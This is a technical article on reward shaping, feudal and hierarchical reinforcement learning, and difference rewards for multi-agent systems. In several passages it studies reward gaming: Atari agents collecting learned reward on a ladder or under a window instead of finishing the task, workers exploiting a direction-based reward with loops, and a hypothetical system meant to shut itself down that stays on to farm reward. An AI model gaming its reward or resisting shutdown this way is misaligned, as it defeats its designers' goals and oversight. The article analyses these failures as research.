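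The value of every action in a state therefore falls by the same number, $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages do not change. Ng and colleagues prove that the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, since the same shift applies to any policy. This matters because learners often stop short of the best policy. Skalse and colleagues would call the rewards with and without the bonus unhackable with respect to each other, because they rank all policies identically.

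The ideal potential for a state is its value under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in every state would have a value of zero and every worse action a negative value, so the learner would not need to look further ahead. Designers don't know these values in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough to help.

Klassen describes an estimate of this kind for a robot that must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. If the whole trip takes about $t$ steps and the robot has collected $n$ flags, the potential is $-(5-n-0.5)\,t/5$. For a 40-step trip, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The robot gets a bonus for each flag only once because the state records which flags it has. A subgoal reward is therefore safe if it depends on a change in progress rather than on repeating an event.

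### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee how quickly a learner finds them. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that it was much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses.

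The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. When the discount factor is 1, the proof Klassen presents assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more rewards are available. If end states have different potentials, the term $\Phi(s_T)$ depends on where the learner finishes, and the bonus can change which policy is best.

For a subtask, this may be what the designer wants. In Dietterich's two-room maze, pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 at the doors made the robot choose the better door. These pseudo-rewards act like potentials at the subtask's end states. If the designer set both to zero to satisfy the theorem, the robot would go back to choosing the nearer door, whatever the potentials inside the room. Safe shaping helps the robot learn a subtask's best policy sooner, but it cannot correct a subtask whose rewards don't account for what comes next.

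The theorem also takes the original reward as given. If the owner of a cleaning robot wrongly rewards it for the number of clean rooms, potential-based bonuses will only help it learn to maximise that number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the set of optimal policies.

When several agents learn together, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. But it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, found that shaping could make a team's final performance better or worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, workers trained on the minimum of their rewards could end up both cooperating or both defecting, since both outcomes are stable.

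A reward cascade raises a further problem because workers' bonuses can be included in their manager's reward. This does no harm when the discount factor is 1, because the sum of changes in potential over several workers or steps is itself a change in potential. A manager that observes the relevant states therefore has the same best policy as it would without the bonuses.

With discounting, this works only if the levels discount consistently. Suppose a worker waits in a state with a potential of 10. At a discount factor of 0.99, its bonus is −0.1 per step. A manager that acts every four steps and adds up the bonuses receives −0.4, but a potential-based bonus at its own level would be only −0.1. The manager therefore loses an extra 0.3 per decision for keeping the worker in a promising state. The simplest precaution, which MAXQ takes, is to keep the bonuses out of the reward passed up to the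 manager.

### When a stepping stone is worth more than the goal

A small reward in the wrong place can produce the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows this in an environment with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state −1 and the terminal state a large reward, $M$. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. From the instrumental state it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which leads back to the common state. The agent tries to maximise its average reward per step.

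One full round takes an average of $1/\epsilon + 2$ steps and earns $M - 1$. Going round and round is the best policy if $M$ is large, and its average reward is

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

Now suppose the designers use a proxy reward that is correct everywhere except at the instrumental state, where it gives $M/20$ instead of −1. The terminal state still gives 20 times as much. With $M = 100$, the outcome depends on $\epsilon$:

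| | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a round | 102 steps | 12 steps |
| Proxy reward per step for going round | 1.03 | 8.75 |
| Proxy reward per step for staying at the instrumental state | 5 | 5 |
| Better policy by the proxy | Stay | Go round |
| True reward per step under that policy | −1 | 8.25 |

When $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the agent can collect 5 at every step by staying, but 100 only about once every hundred steps. It therefore stays at the instrumental state forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average. With this proxy, staying is better whenever $\epsilon$ is below 1/19, however large $M$ is.

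The paper's main theorem covers proxies that mix the true reward $r$ with the value function $V_*$, which measures how good a state is for what comes later. Apart from a change of scale or a constant, such a proxy has the form

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*,$$

where $\beta$ is the degree to which it confuses means with ends. For any fixed minimum degree $\beta_*$ above zero, an agent that maximises the proxy gets a true average reward of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof uses $M > 9/\beta_*^2$ and $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$. With $\beta_* = 0.1$, for example, an $M$ above 900 and an $\epsilon$ below about 0.033 are sufficient.

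For any amount of confusion, however small, some environments of this kind make it disastrous. But in any one environment where going round is best, a small enough amount of confusion does no harm. The theorem therefore shows how fragile a reward can be, but not that most rewards are that fragile.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it rewards a change in value instead of the value itself. If the designers used $M/20$ as a potential, with no discounting, the agent would gain 5 on entering the instrumental state, gain nothing by staying, and lose 5 on leaving.

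This confusion can arise when a system learns its reward from human choices, because a common learning method assumes people ignore what an outcome leads to. With unlimited data on choices between single steps, the learned reward then equals the value function, apart from a constant. In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, using this learned reward produces the worst outcome for any $M$ above about 1.01.

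An environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often but can easily return to states that are valuable only as a route to them. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, while the agent could collect the learned reward on the ladder repeatedly. In the same experiments, an agent playing Private Eye kept collecting learned reward by moving left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

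*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also gives two hypothetical examples. A therapy system that learns from transcripts might keep asking patients with obsessive compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute, without ever building up to a cure that would end the sessions. A system meant to shut itself down might stay on to keep collecting rewards for steps towards shutting down. The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and the paper describes its definition of confusion as probably too strict for real settings.

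### Training one layer at a time

Designers can also train skills separately, which avoids mixing intermediate rewards with the final one. Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso developed this approach, called layered learning, for simulated robot soccer in the late 1990s. They considered it futile to learn intelligent play directly from the simulator's basic commands. Andre and Teller quote this view and set out to disprove it.

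Stone and Veloso first trained a player to intercept a moving ball. They then froze this skill and used it to train the next layer of their system, which estimated whether a pass to a particular teammate would succeed. Another layer used these estimates to learn where to pass.

Freezing each layer once it is trained gives the next layer a stable problem, much as a parent task in MAXQ can settle once its subtasks have. It also prevents a player from distorting its passing to get more rewards for interceptions, because the interception skill is no longer being trained. But the upper layer has to work with whatever the lower one learned. In another failure that Popov and colleagues describe, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. If they had frozen that grasp, training on the stacking step could not have changed it.

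Patrick MacAlpine and Stone later developed overlapping layered learning, which relaxes the freezing of earlier skills. Their simulated robots learned some skills independently, then retrained the parts where one skill affects another, so a lower skill could adapt to the next without relearning everything. Their team learned 19 behaviours this way and won RoboCup's 3D simulation league in 2014, scoring 52 goals and conceding none. That record reflects the whole team, so it doesn't show how much the retraining helped.

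Some recent robots still combine separately trained skills. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) describes a soccer system with four learned sub-behaviours, each with its own observations and actions. During games, hand-written rules choose among them, so the team can adjust its strategy quickly. This design has no upper-level learner that could exploit a badly chosen bonus, but people have to notice when a sub-behaviour performs worse than they expected and correct the rules themselves.

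## Can the upper level set rewards that keep the lower level aligned?

In feudal reinforcement learning, a manager sets the rewards for the level below it. The manager is itself a learner, so designers do not have to fix every subgoal reward in advance.

### Rewarding workers for obedience

Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a system for finding a goal in a maze. They split a square maze into quarters, split each quarter again, and continue down to single squares. Each region has a manager that can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search the current region. The order becomes part of what the lower level observes.

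Under this reward rule, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out an order, even if the order was a mistake. It gives no reward if the order isn't carried out, even if the result is what the manager needed. Suppose a manager sends its worker to the storeroom to find a parcel, but the parcel is in the office. The worker gets the full reward for going to the storeroom and nothing for going to the office instead, even if it finds the parcel there.

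The benefit is that workers can become good at following orders before any manager has learned which orders are useful. In the maze, the lower levels learned to get around first, and the upper levels then learned where to send them.

Dayan and Hinton let a manager update its estimate for an order only if every level below obeyed. Otherwise, the manager in the example would credit the storeroom order with a parcel that the worker found in the office. The system also needs a time limit for impossible orders, such as one to search for the goal in a region that does not contain it.

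On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower at first than a learner without a hierarchy because it wasted many moves on orders it could not yet carry out, but it later became much faster. When the researchers moved the goal, the feudal system first had to learn not to search the old location. It could then explore efficiently because it already knew how to get around. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about the exact learning curves because they made little effort to tune either system.

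### What a manager can correct

A manager that can add to its workers' rewards can resolve conflicts that a manager that can only send them signals cannot. Suppose the manager in the earlier prisoner's dilemma adds 2.5 to a worker's reward for cooperating. If its partner cooperates, the worker now gets 5.5 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Both workers then learn to cooperate, and the task reward rises from 2 to 6.

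A worker's reward depends on how well the outcome matches its manager's order, so it is aligned with the global objective only while the order is right. The top manager learns from the task reward, so it can learn to stop giving bad orders, but it cannot correct a problem that its orders cannot express.

Suppose the shortest route to the storeroom passes a vase, and breaking the vase reduces the team's reward by 5. Each time the worker breaks it, the manager's reward falls by 5, but the worker still earns its full reward for reaching the storeroom. If the manager can only tell the worker which room to go to, it can stop sending the worker to the storeroom but cannot tell it to go around the vase.

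Dayan and Hinton's maze had a milder version of this problem. Because of how they had divided the maze, the trained system moved north at one square where south was better. They note that a worker could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the manager's own orders. But if every worker had that information about every level above, each would have to learn the whole problem, and the hierarchy would lose its purpose.

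### How strictly should designers hide the reward?

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the rule. Their system has one manager and one worker, both neural networks. The manager represents each situation as a list of numbers, $s_t$, and its goal, $g_t$, is a direction in which those numbers should change over the next $c$ steps. The worker's reward for following the goals is

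$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right).$$

The cosine is 1 if the situation changed in exactly the direction the manager set, 0 if it changed at right angles to it, and −1 if it changed in the opposite direction. The worker learns from the environment's reward plus this goal reward multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1.

On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the system completed the first room within 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. A comparable network without a hierarchy took over 300 million steps to reach 400 points and stayed at that score until about 900 million.

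Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested a worker that received only the goal reward, as Dayan and Hinton had proposed, and it did worse than the full system. But the best weight for the goal reward varied by game. Heavier weights went with higher scores on Gravitar and Amidar, while a lower weight was best on some other games.

Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, stayed closer to the original rule but had several workers act at once. In one of their tasks, a speaker that cannot move sees which landmark is the target, and a listener that does not know the target has to reach it. Both agents would normally learn from the listener's distance to the correct landmark. Ahilan and Dayan instead made the speaker the manager and rewarded the listener for approaching whichever landmark the speaker named.

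With twelve landmarks, their system scored −7.8 per episode, where 0 would be perfect. MADDPG, a method in which the agents shared the task reward, scored −16.0, and an agent that went to the middle of the landmarks scored −19.6. With only three landmarks, hiding the reward did not help, and both methods scored about −6.6.

In a second task, three workers had to cover three targets without colliding. Ahilan and Dayan gave the collision penalty to the workers that collided and the reward for covering targets to the manager. This avoids the problem with the vase, because the agents that can prevent the damage are also penalized for it. The workers covered more than twice as many targets as agents trained with MADDPG, and the MADDPG agents collided over four times as often. However, the MADDPG agents shared every collision penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the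 task reward.

### Goals that teach a worker nothing

If a worker cannot reach a goal or make measurable progress towards it, all its actions earn the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Ahilan and Dayan point out that a manager can also discard a useful goal early in training only because its workers have not yet learned to reach it.

As remedies, they trained the workers for 10,000 episodes before the manager started learning and made the manager repeat each message for 8 of the 25 steps in an episode. The repetition mattered more. Without it, the system did about as well as MADDPG, because the manager kept changing its goals before a worker could make progress toward them.

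Vezhnevets and colleagues reduced the problem of unreachable goals by using directions as goals. A worker can often move a little way in a direction even if it cannot reach a particular place. A version that used fixed destinations as goals did worse.

A goal can also be too easy to meet. In FeUdal Networks, the manager learns both the goals and the numerical description of each situation. It could make its goals appear to be met by changing the description, without directing the worker any better. Vezhnevets and colleagues prevent this by ignoring the effect on the description when they update the manager's goals.

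A worker might exploit the cosine too, because it measures direction but not distance. Suppose the manager sets "east" as the goal and compares each position only with the one before. A worker that takes three short steps east and one long step back west earns 3 and loses 1, although it ends where it started. If a wall blocks the way east, this loop pays better than waiting at the wall. Klissarov and colleagues describe a later system, HIRO, whose reward avoids this loophole:

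$$r_t = -\left\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \right\rVert$$

Here the goal specifies the size of the change as well as its direction, and the worker loses reward for any difference between the requested and actual changes.

Marzi, Khehra and Cini (2023), in *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, encountered related problems with simulated walking robots. The manager's goals in their method depend partly on the worker's current state, so they consider the scoring rule critical for avoiding degenerate solutions. For example, if the goal were always the worker's present position, a rule that rewarded closeness to the goal would reward standing still. They also warn that intermediate levels can settle on poor behaviour if they learn only from goal rewards, so they added the environment's reward at every level. When they removed the goal reward, the robots were more likely to get stuck in poor gaits,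 such as jumping instead of walking.

Training every level on the environment's reward alone can make goals meaningless. Klissarov and colleagues describe how, in option-critic systems, often either each skill shrinks to a single step, so the upper level chooses every action, or one skill runs all the time, so the upper level has no choices to make. A small penalty for switching skills discourages single-step skills, but designers have to choose its size for each environment.

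### Rewarding workers for beating expectations

All of the feudal designs above need a rule for scoring how well a worker has met its goal. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, found a way to do without one. In their single-agent system, an upper level chooses a skill, which runs for $k$ steps. The skill's reward at each step is

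$$r^l = \frac{1}{k}\left[r^h_t + \gamma_h V_h(s_{t+k}) - V_h(s_t)\right],$$

where $r^h_t$ is the environment's total reward over the $k$ steps and $V_h$ is the upper level's estimate of the reward still to come. The expression in brackets is an estimate of the upper level's advantage.

Suppose the upper level predicts a total reward of 10 from the current state. Five steps later, the agent has received 2 and the upper level predicts another 9. Ignoring discounting, the new total of 11 is 1 more than predicted, so the skill gets a reward of 0.2 for each of the five steps. If the upper level had predicted only 7 more, the skill would have gotten a reward of −0.2 per step, even though the agent would still have received 2 from the environment.

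The expression has the same form as a task reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the upper level's value estimate as the potential. Li and colleagues note the similarity. The upper level learns this potential, so a designer doesn't have to supply it. As with other potential-based bonuses, a skill gains nothing from loops at the upper level's time scale.

The method depends on those value estimates, which are of little use until the agent has reached some rewards. Li and colleagues therefore started with skills trained in advance and let them adapt to the task. Within 200 training rounds, a simulated swimmer learned to reach the goal of a maze in almost every attempt. A learner without a hierarchy almost never succeeded, and a system that kept the same skills frozen learned more slowly and did worse in the end.

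### One goal through three levels

Marzi, Alippi and Cini extended this idea to many agents and several levels in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the three-level form of their system, HiMPo, a manager sends goals to sub-managers, which send goals to the workers that act in the environment. Each goal is a list of numbers that has no meaning at the start of training. Neighbouring workers can also exchange messages, as can neighbouring sub-managers.

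A sub-manager sets new goals every $\alpha$ steps, and the manager every $K\alpha$ steps. Let $\bar r^{\,w}_t$ be the environment's reward to worker $w$ at step $t$, and let $C_s$ be the workers under sub-manager $s$. The manager's reward for the goal it sends to $s$ is the average total that those workers earn while the goal is in force:

$$r^{m \to s}_t = \underset{w \in C_s}{\text{mean}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{K\alpha-1} \bar r^{\,w}_{t+k}$$

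The manager's advantage, $A_m$, is this reward plus the change in the manager's estimate of future reward, as in Li and colleagues' formula. Each sub-manager receives a share of that advantage, plus the reward that the worker earned while following the sub-manager's own goal:

$$r^{s \to w}_t = \frac{A_m}{K} + \sum_{k=0}^{\alpha-1} \bar r^{\,w}_{t+k}$$

The sub-manager's advantage for that goal, $A_s$, then becomes the worker's reward, spread evenly over $\alpha$ steps:

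$$r^w_t = \frac{A_s}{\alpha}$$

Workers therefore never receive the environment's reward directly. It goes to the managers, which then send the workers a signal indicating whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

Suppose the manager sends a goal to a sub-manager with two workers, A and B. With $K = 2$ and $\alpha = 5$, the manager's goal lasts ten steps, and the sub-manager sends each worker two goals in that time. A earns 6 in the first five steps and 2 in the next five, while B earns 1 and then 3. Their totals are 8 and 4, so the manager's reward is 6. If the manager's estimate of future reward falls from 20 to 17 over the ten steps, its advantage is 6 + 17 − 20 = 3. The table covers the sub-manager's first goal to each worker, ignoring discounting.

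| Calculation for the first five steps | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the manager's advantage (3 ÷ 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Worker's reward from the environment | 6 | 1 |
| Sub-manager's reward for its goal | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Change in the sub-manager's estimate of future reward | 25 − 30 = −5 | 26 − 30 = −4 |
| Sub-manager's advantage | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Worker's reward at each step | 0.5 | −0.3 |

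B collected something, but less than the sub-manager predicted, so it loses 0.3 at each step. All five actions receive the same reward, so B needs many such intervals to learn which ones caused the shortfall.

The goals do not appear in any of these calculations and affect the rewards only by changing what the agents do. A HiMPo worker that ignores a bad goal and gets a good result therefore earns a high reward, whereas under Dayan and Hinton's rule it would earn nothing. HiMPo keeps the environment's reward hidden from workers but no longer rewards them simply for obeying.

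### Three alignment theorems

HiMPo comes with a proof for each level. The global objective is the expected return of a typical worker, with discounting at the manager's pace:

$$\eta = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t = 0,\, K\alpha,\, 2K\alpha, \dots} \gamma^{t/K\alpha} \sum_{k=0}^{K\alpha-1} \bar r^{\,w}_{t+k}\right]$$

The theorems state that a policy that maximises the manager's, sub-manager's or worker's own return also maximises this objective, under the following assumptions:

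| Level | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Manager | All workers are alike, and the other levels' policies stay fixed |
| Sub-manager | As above; the manager's and sub-manager's discount factors are close to 1, and $K$ is not too large |
| Worker | As above; the worker's discount factor is also close to 1, and $\alpha$ is not too large |

The manager's case is simple. If all workers have the same expected return, the average over a group equals the return of any one of them. For the lower levels, the proof adds up advantages over time. Let $r_j$ be the manager's reward for its $j$-th goal and $V_j$ its value estimate when it sets that goal. As with potential-based shaping, the value estimates cancel:

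$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j \left[r_j + \gamma V_{j+1} - V_j\right] = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j r_j - V_0$$

The estimate $V_0$ comes from the policies before the update, so changing a lower level's policy cannot affect it. Maximising the sum of advantages is therefore the same as maximising the manager's return. The sub-manager's and worker's objectives are each a positive multiple of the global objective plus a constant, so each ranks all of its level's policies as the global objective does while the other levels stay fixed. This is the strict condition that Skalse and colleagues require for two rewards to be unhackable.

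The result is only approximate for the lower levels because, as in TAG, levels that act at different speeds discount later rewards differently. The manager's value estimates partly make up for this, since a worker gets credit as soon as it raises the estimated value.

The proofs also assume that each worker keeps the same sub-manager throughout an episode. In HiMPo's robot experiments, workers change sub-managers as they move around, and the experiments use a modified worker reward for that case.

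The assumption furthest from practice is that only one level learns at a time. In HiMPo's experiments, all levels learned at once, so the value estimates used to compute a worker's reward kept changing. The justification for training all levels at once comes from Li and colleagues, who found that updating both of their levels with the same batch of experience did no harm and was about twice as fast as alternating. However, they tested a single agent with two levels, while HiMPo's experiments involve up to ten agents and three levels.

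### Whose return do the theorems protect?

The global objective in these theorems is the return of one typical worker, which can hide conflicts between workers' interests. Suppose two identical workers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma under a single manager. If both always follow the same policy, cooperation is best, since each earns 3 instead of 1. But an algorithm such as PPO evaluates each worker's action by that worker's own reward, given its partner's action, so both workers still learn to defect.

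HiMPo's designers recommend two levels for settings with partly selfish agents and say that deeper hierarchies assume cooperation. In a three-level hierarchy, workers do share some rewards, because the manager's reward is a group average. If both players have the same sub-manager, each worker's reward is its own payoff plus the pair's average, apart from constants:

| Partner's choice | Worker cooperates | Worker defects |
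|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 |
| Defects | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Each worker now does best by choosing the opposite of what its partner chooses. In Willis and colleagues' terms, each keeps 75% of its own reward, but cooperation is dominant in this game only when each keeps less than 60%.

Workers in different groups share no reward, because the manager's reward for a goal covers only the workers under the sub-manager given that goal. As with the middle agents in TAG, a goal can look successful even if it harms another group more than it helps its own.

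### Changing the workers' reward

HiMPo's designers tested their reward scheme by replacing parts of it, including in a foraging game with ten agents. Agents earn a reward immediately for eating food. Delivering food to a fixed location earns nothing at the time but lengthens the episode, which gives everyone more time to eat. The hierarchy had two levels, so each worker learned from the manager's advantage.

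In the second test, which used three levels, robots explored an area and earned rewards for visiting new cells. The table shows average returns over eight runs for foraging and six for exploration.

| What the workers learned from | Foraging, easy | Foraging, medium | Foraging, hard | 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the level above (HiMPo) | 1467 | 1221 | 1168 | 66 | 102 | 121 |
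| Advantage and environment's reward | 1682 | 768 | 381 | 68 | 91 | 117 |
| Environment's reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 | 73 | 103 | 117 |

On the hard foraging map, only the workers with pure advantage rewards did well. Agents trained with every competing method learned to eat food for its immediate reward instead of delivering it.

A simple calculation suggests why the advantage helps. Suppose eating an item earns 1, delivering it adds ten steps to the episode, and each agent earns an average of 0.3 per step. Delivery is then worth 3 to the worker, but with the environment's reward alone, the worker receives that benefit only at the end of the episode. A manager that observes how much time is left can immediately raise its estimate of future reward by about 3, so the worker gets credit within the same five-step interval. Adding the environment's reward makes eating more attractive again.

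The pattern did not hold everywhere. On the easy map, workers that learned from both rewards scored highest, although results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. In robot exploration, the differences were small, perhaps because each new cell brings an immediate reward and short-term and long-term rewards conflict less. Vezhnevets and colleagues had also found that a worker did better with some of the environment's reward than without it. Hiding the reward seems to help most when the quickest reward leads away from the best long-term strategy.

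These scores are weak evidence about alignment. In the two-level foraging game, a worker trained only on the environment's reward maximises its own return. Apart from discounting, that return is the global objective in the theorems, so this worker is also aligned in their sense, yet it scored 375 on the hard map instead of 1168. The gap more likely reflects how soon workers get credit for delivering food and how heavily they discount the future. The researchers compared only final scores and did not measure how often a higher worker reward coincided with a better global result.

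In another variant, tested on robot exploration, the researchers removed each worker's own earnings from the sub-managers' rewards, leaving only the share of the manager's advantage. The proof of alignment still holds, but the average returns fell to 33, 52 and 67, roughly half those of the full system. With this reward, all the goals that a sub-manager sends during one of the manager's intervals receive the same reward, even if one worker did well and another did nothing.

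HiMPo had similar trouble in a combat game based on StarCraft II. Every agent there receives the same reward from the environment, so the manager had to infer each worker's contribution from it. HiMPo did better than the other systems that passed messages between agents, but worse than independent PPO agents and MAPPO.

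## Can a local reward be derived from its effect on the overall result?

Instead of leaving a learner to infer each agent's contribution to a shared reward, as in HiMPo's StarCraft experiment, designers can try to calculate it. An agent's difference reward is the global result minus the result the team would have had without that agent:

$$D_i(z) = J(z) - J(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ describes what all the agents did, and $z_{-i}$ leaves out agent $i$. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) sets out a general theory of such rewards.

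*Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) applies the idea to planetary rovers, where a second look at the same target adds nothing. Suppose there are two rovers and two targets, and each target covered by at least one rover is worth 1 to the team.

| Positions | Team result | Reward for covering any target | Shared team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
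| Both rovers on target A | 1 | 1 each | 1 each | 0 each |
| One rover on each target | 2 | 1 each | 2 each | 1 each |

When both rovers are on target A, the team would still earn 1 if either one were removed, so each gets a reward of 0. A rover that moves to the free target gets 1, because without it the team's result would fall from 2 to 1. A reward for covering any target would be 1 in both cases, so it would give a rover no reason to move.

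### Alignment and sensitivity

Wolpert and Tumer want a local reward to have two properties. First, it should rank an agent's actions as the global objective does when the other agents' actions are fixed, a strict form of alignment that they call "factored". Difference rewards always have this property because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action, so any change in that action changes the difference reward $D_i$ and the global objective $J$ by the same amount. The average changes are therefore equal too, so a difference reward cannot rank outcomes correctly and still favour the wrong policy, as the cleaning robot's reward did.

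Difference rewards would also solve the problem of the two robots in a narrow passage. The team's reward is 2 higher when A backs up than when A stands still, so A's difference reward for backing up is 2 and A learns to do it.

The other property is sensitivity, meaning that an agent's reward depends mainly on its own actions. A shared team reward is perfectly aligned but not very sensitive. Yliniemi and colleagues point out that an agent in a team of 100 may control only 1% of its reward. If it does nothing while the others improve, its reward rises and it learns to keep doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which usually motivate employees better in small companies than in large ones.

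Suppose a useful action adds 1 to the team's result, while the contributions of 99 other agents vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of those contributions then has a standard deviation of about 10. An agent trained on the team total would need to try the action about 400 times to reduce the noise in its average to half the size of the effect. If the agents' contributions add up, a difference reward removes all of this noise.

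### Sixty agents and a crowded bar

In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer tested their rewards on a game in which 60 agents each choose a night of the week to visit a bar. In the simplest version, a night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/3}$ to the group, which peaks at three visitors and falls towards zero as more agents attend.

The best plan sends three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a total of about 6.6. Spreading the agents evenly gives only about 3.4. If visitors split each night's value equally, an agent on the crowded night earns almost nothing but would earn 0.26 by joining a night with three visitors. That move would lower the smaller night's value from 1.10 to 1.05, so the agent's difference reward would be −0.05 for moving and almost exactly zero for staying. With the difference reward, the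 agent therefore stays.

The best plan maximises total enjoyment by giving 42 agents a miserable evening, and difference rewards teach them to accept it.

In the experiments, agents trained on the shared reward performed poorly even though that reward is aligned. With the best difference reward, the group quickly reached the optimum, and the difference reward's advantage over the shared reward grew with the number of agents.

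### Compared with what?

"Without this agent" can mean several things, so designers have to choose a default action to compare with. Wolpert and Tumer tried three defaults in the bar game: staying at home, attending every night, and attending one-seventh of each night. The agents could not choose any of these themselves. The one-seventh default worked best, staying at home did quite well, and attending every night did badly when agents could choose only one night.

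All three defaults are equally aligned because each subtracts a number that the agent cannot affect, but they remove different amounts of noise. In theory, a nearly ideal choice is to subtract the average result over the agent's own possible actions, with the others' actions fixed. The difference is then much like an advantage, which other designs in this field use as a reward. But the average depends on how often the agent takes each action, which changes as the agent learns, so Wolpert and Tumer used a fixed approximation.

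The default also affects how much information an agent needs. To compare its choice with staying at home, an agent needs only the attendance on the night it chose, whereas the one-seventh default requires the attendance on all seven nights.

### The cost of estimating what would have happened

In the bar game, a formula gives what the overall result would have been without a given agent. In most tasks, removing an agent changes what the others observe and do next, so that result has to be estimated. Yliniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this takes extra computation but report that a simple approximation often works much better than the shared reward.

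*Look Back* (2026) describes several ways to make the estimate. COMA (2018) trains a central network to predict results, then averages over one agent's possible actions while holding the others' fixed. A 2025 method by Bazerghi and colleagues runs the alternatives in a simulator until they rejoin the original course of events. *Look Back* learns a model of how events would have differed, so it does not need to reset a simulator. A learned estimate makes the reward take less computation, but its accuracy depends on how well it predicts situations that never happened.

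Researchers now apply the same idea to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's reward with the reward it would have earned without one of its agents. Removing the agent that writes the final answer would leave no answer to score, so that agent gets a different reward.

Removing an agent can also change the messages that later agents read. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that this shifts the credit for all of the agent's possible messages at a given point by the same amount. The ranking of those messages therefore stays the same, but comparisons between different agents become unreliable. The paper notes that, with language models, researchers can run the alternative instead of predicting its value. They can continue a saved conversation from any point with a different message, whereas they cannot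 return a robot to a past moment.

### Why difference rewards should stay at their own level

Difference rewards do not add up to the team's result. When both rovers are on target A, the team earns 1 but each rover's difference reward is 0. Shapley values, which take more computation because they average each rover's contribution over all possible subteams, would give each rover 0.5.

A manager can prefer a worse plan if the cascade rewards it with the sum of its workers' difference rewards. Suppose one plan sends two rovers to the same target, worth 10, and another sends them to separate targets worth 1 each. The first plan earns the team 10, but its difference rewards add up to 0. The second earns the team 2, and its difference rewards add up to 2. A manager trained on the sum would choose the second plan and earn the team 8 less. As with pseudo-rewards in MAXQ, designers can use difference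 rewards to train the workers, but should pass the original reward upward.

### Learning a local reward for each component

OPTIMAS replaces the explicit calculation with a learned one. The components it tunes, such as language models and search tools, pass their work along to one another. For each component, Wu and colleagues train a local reward as follows:

1. They run the system on a training input up to that component.
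2. They sample two different outputs from the component.
3. They run the rest of the system several times on each output and average the final scores.
4. They label the output with the higher average as the preferred one, $y^+$, and the other as $y^-$.
5. They train a language model to give $y^+$ the higher reward.

The components share one language model, with a small separate output layer for each. Training minimises the ranking loss

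$$-\log \sigma\left(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred output's reward is 2 higher, the loss is 0.13. If the two rewards are equal, it is 0.69, and if the preferred output's reward is 2 lower, it is 2.13.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ideal learned reward is a multiple of the expected global result. One condition is that labels are almost random when two outputs are almost equally good, but nearly always favour an output that is much better. The learned reward then reflects how much better one output is, not only which is better. The loss uses only differences between rewards for the same input, so adding a constant to all the rewards for that input does not change the loss. For the same reason, a difference reward can subtract any default that the agent does not affect.

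As with the cleaning robot, raising the average of a local reward can lower the average global result, even if the local reward ranks outputs correctly. Another lemma in the paper states that this can never happen. But suppose an update raises the local reward by 3 and the global result by 1 on one input, and lowers the local reward by 1 and the global result by 5 on another. Across the two inputs, the average local reward rises by 1 while the average global result falls by 2.

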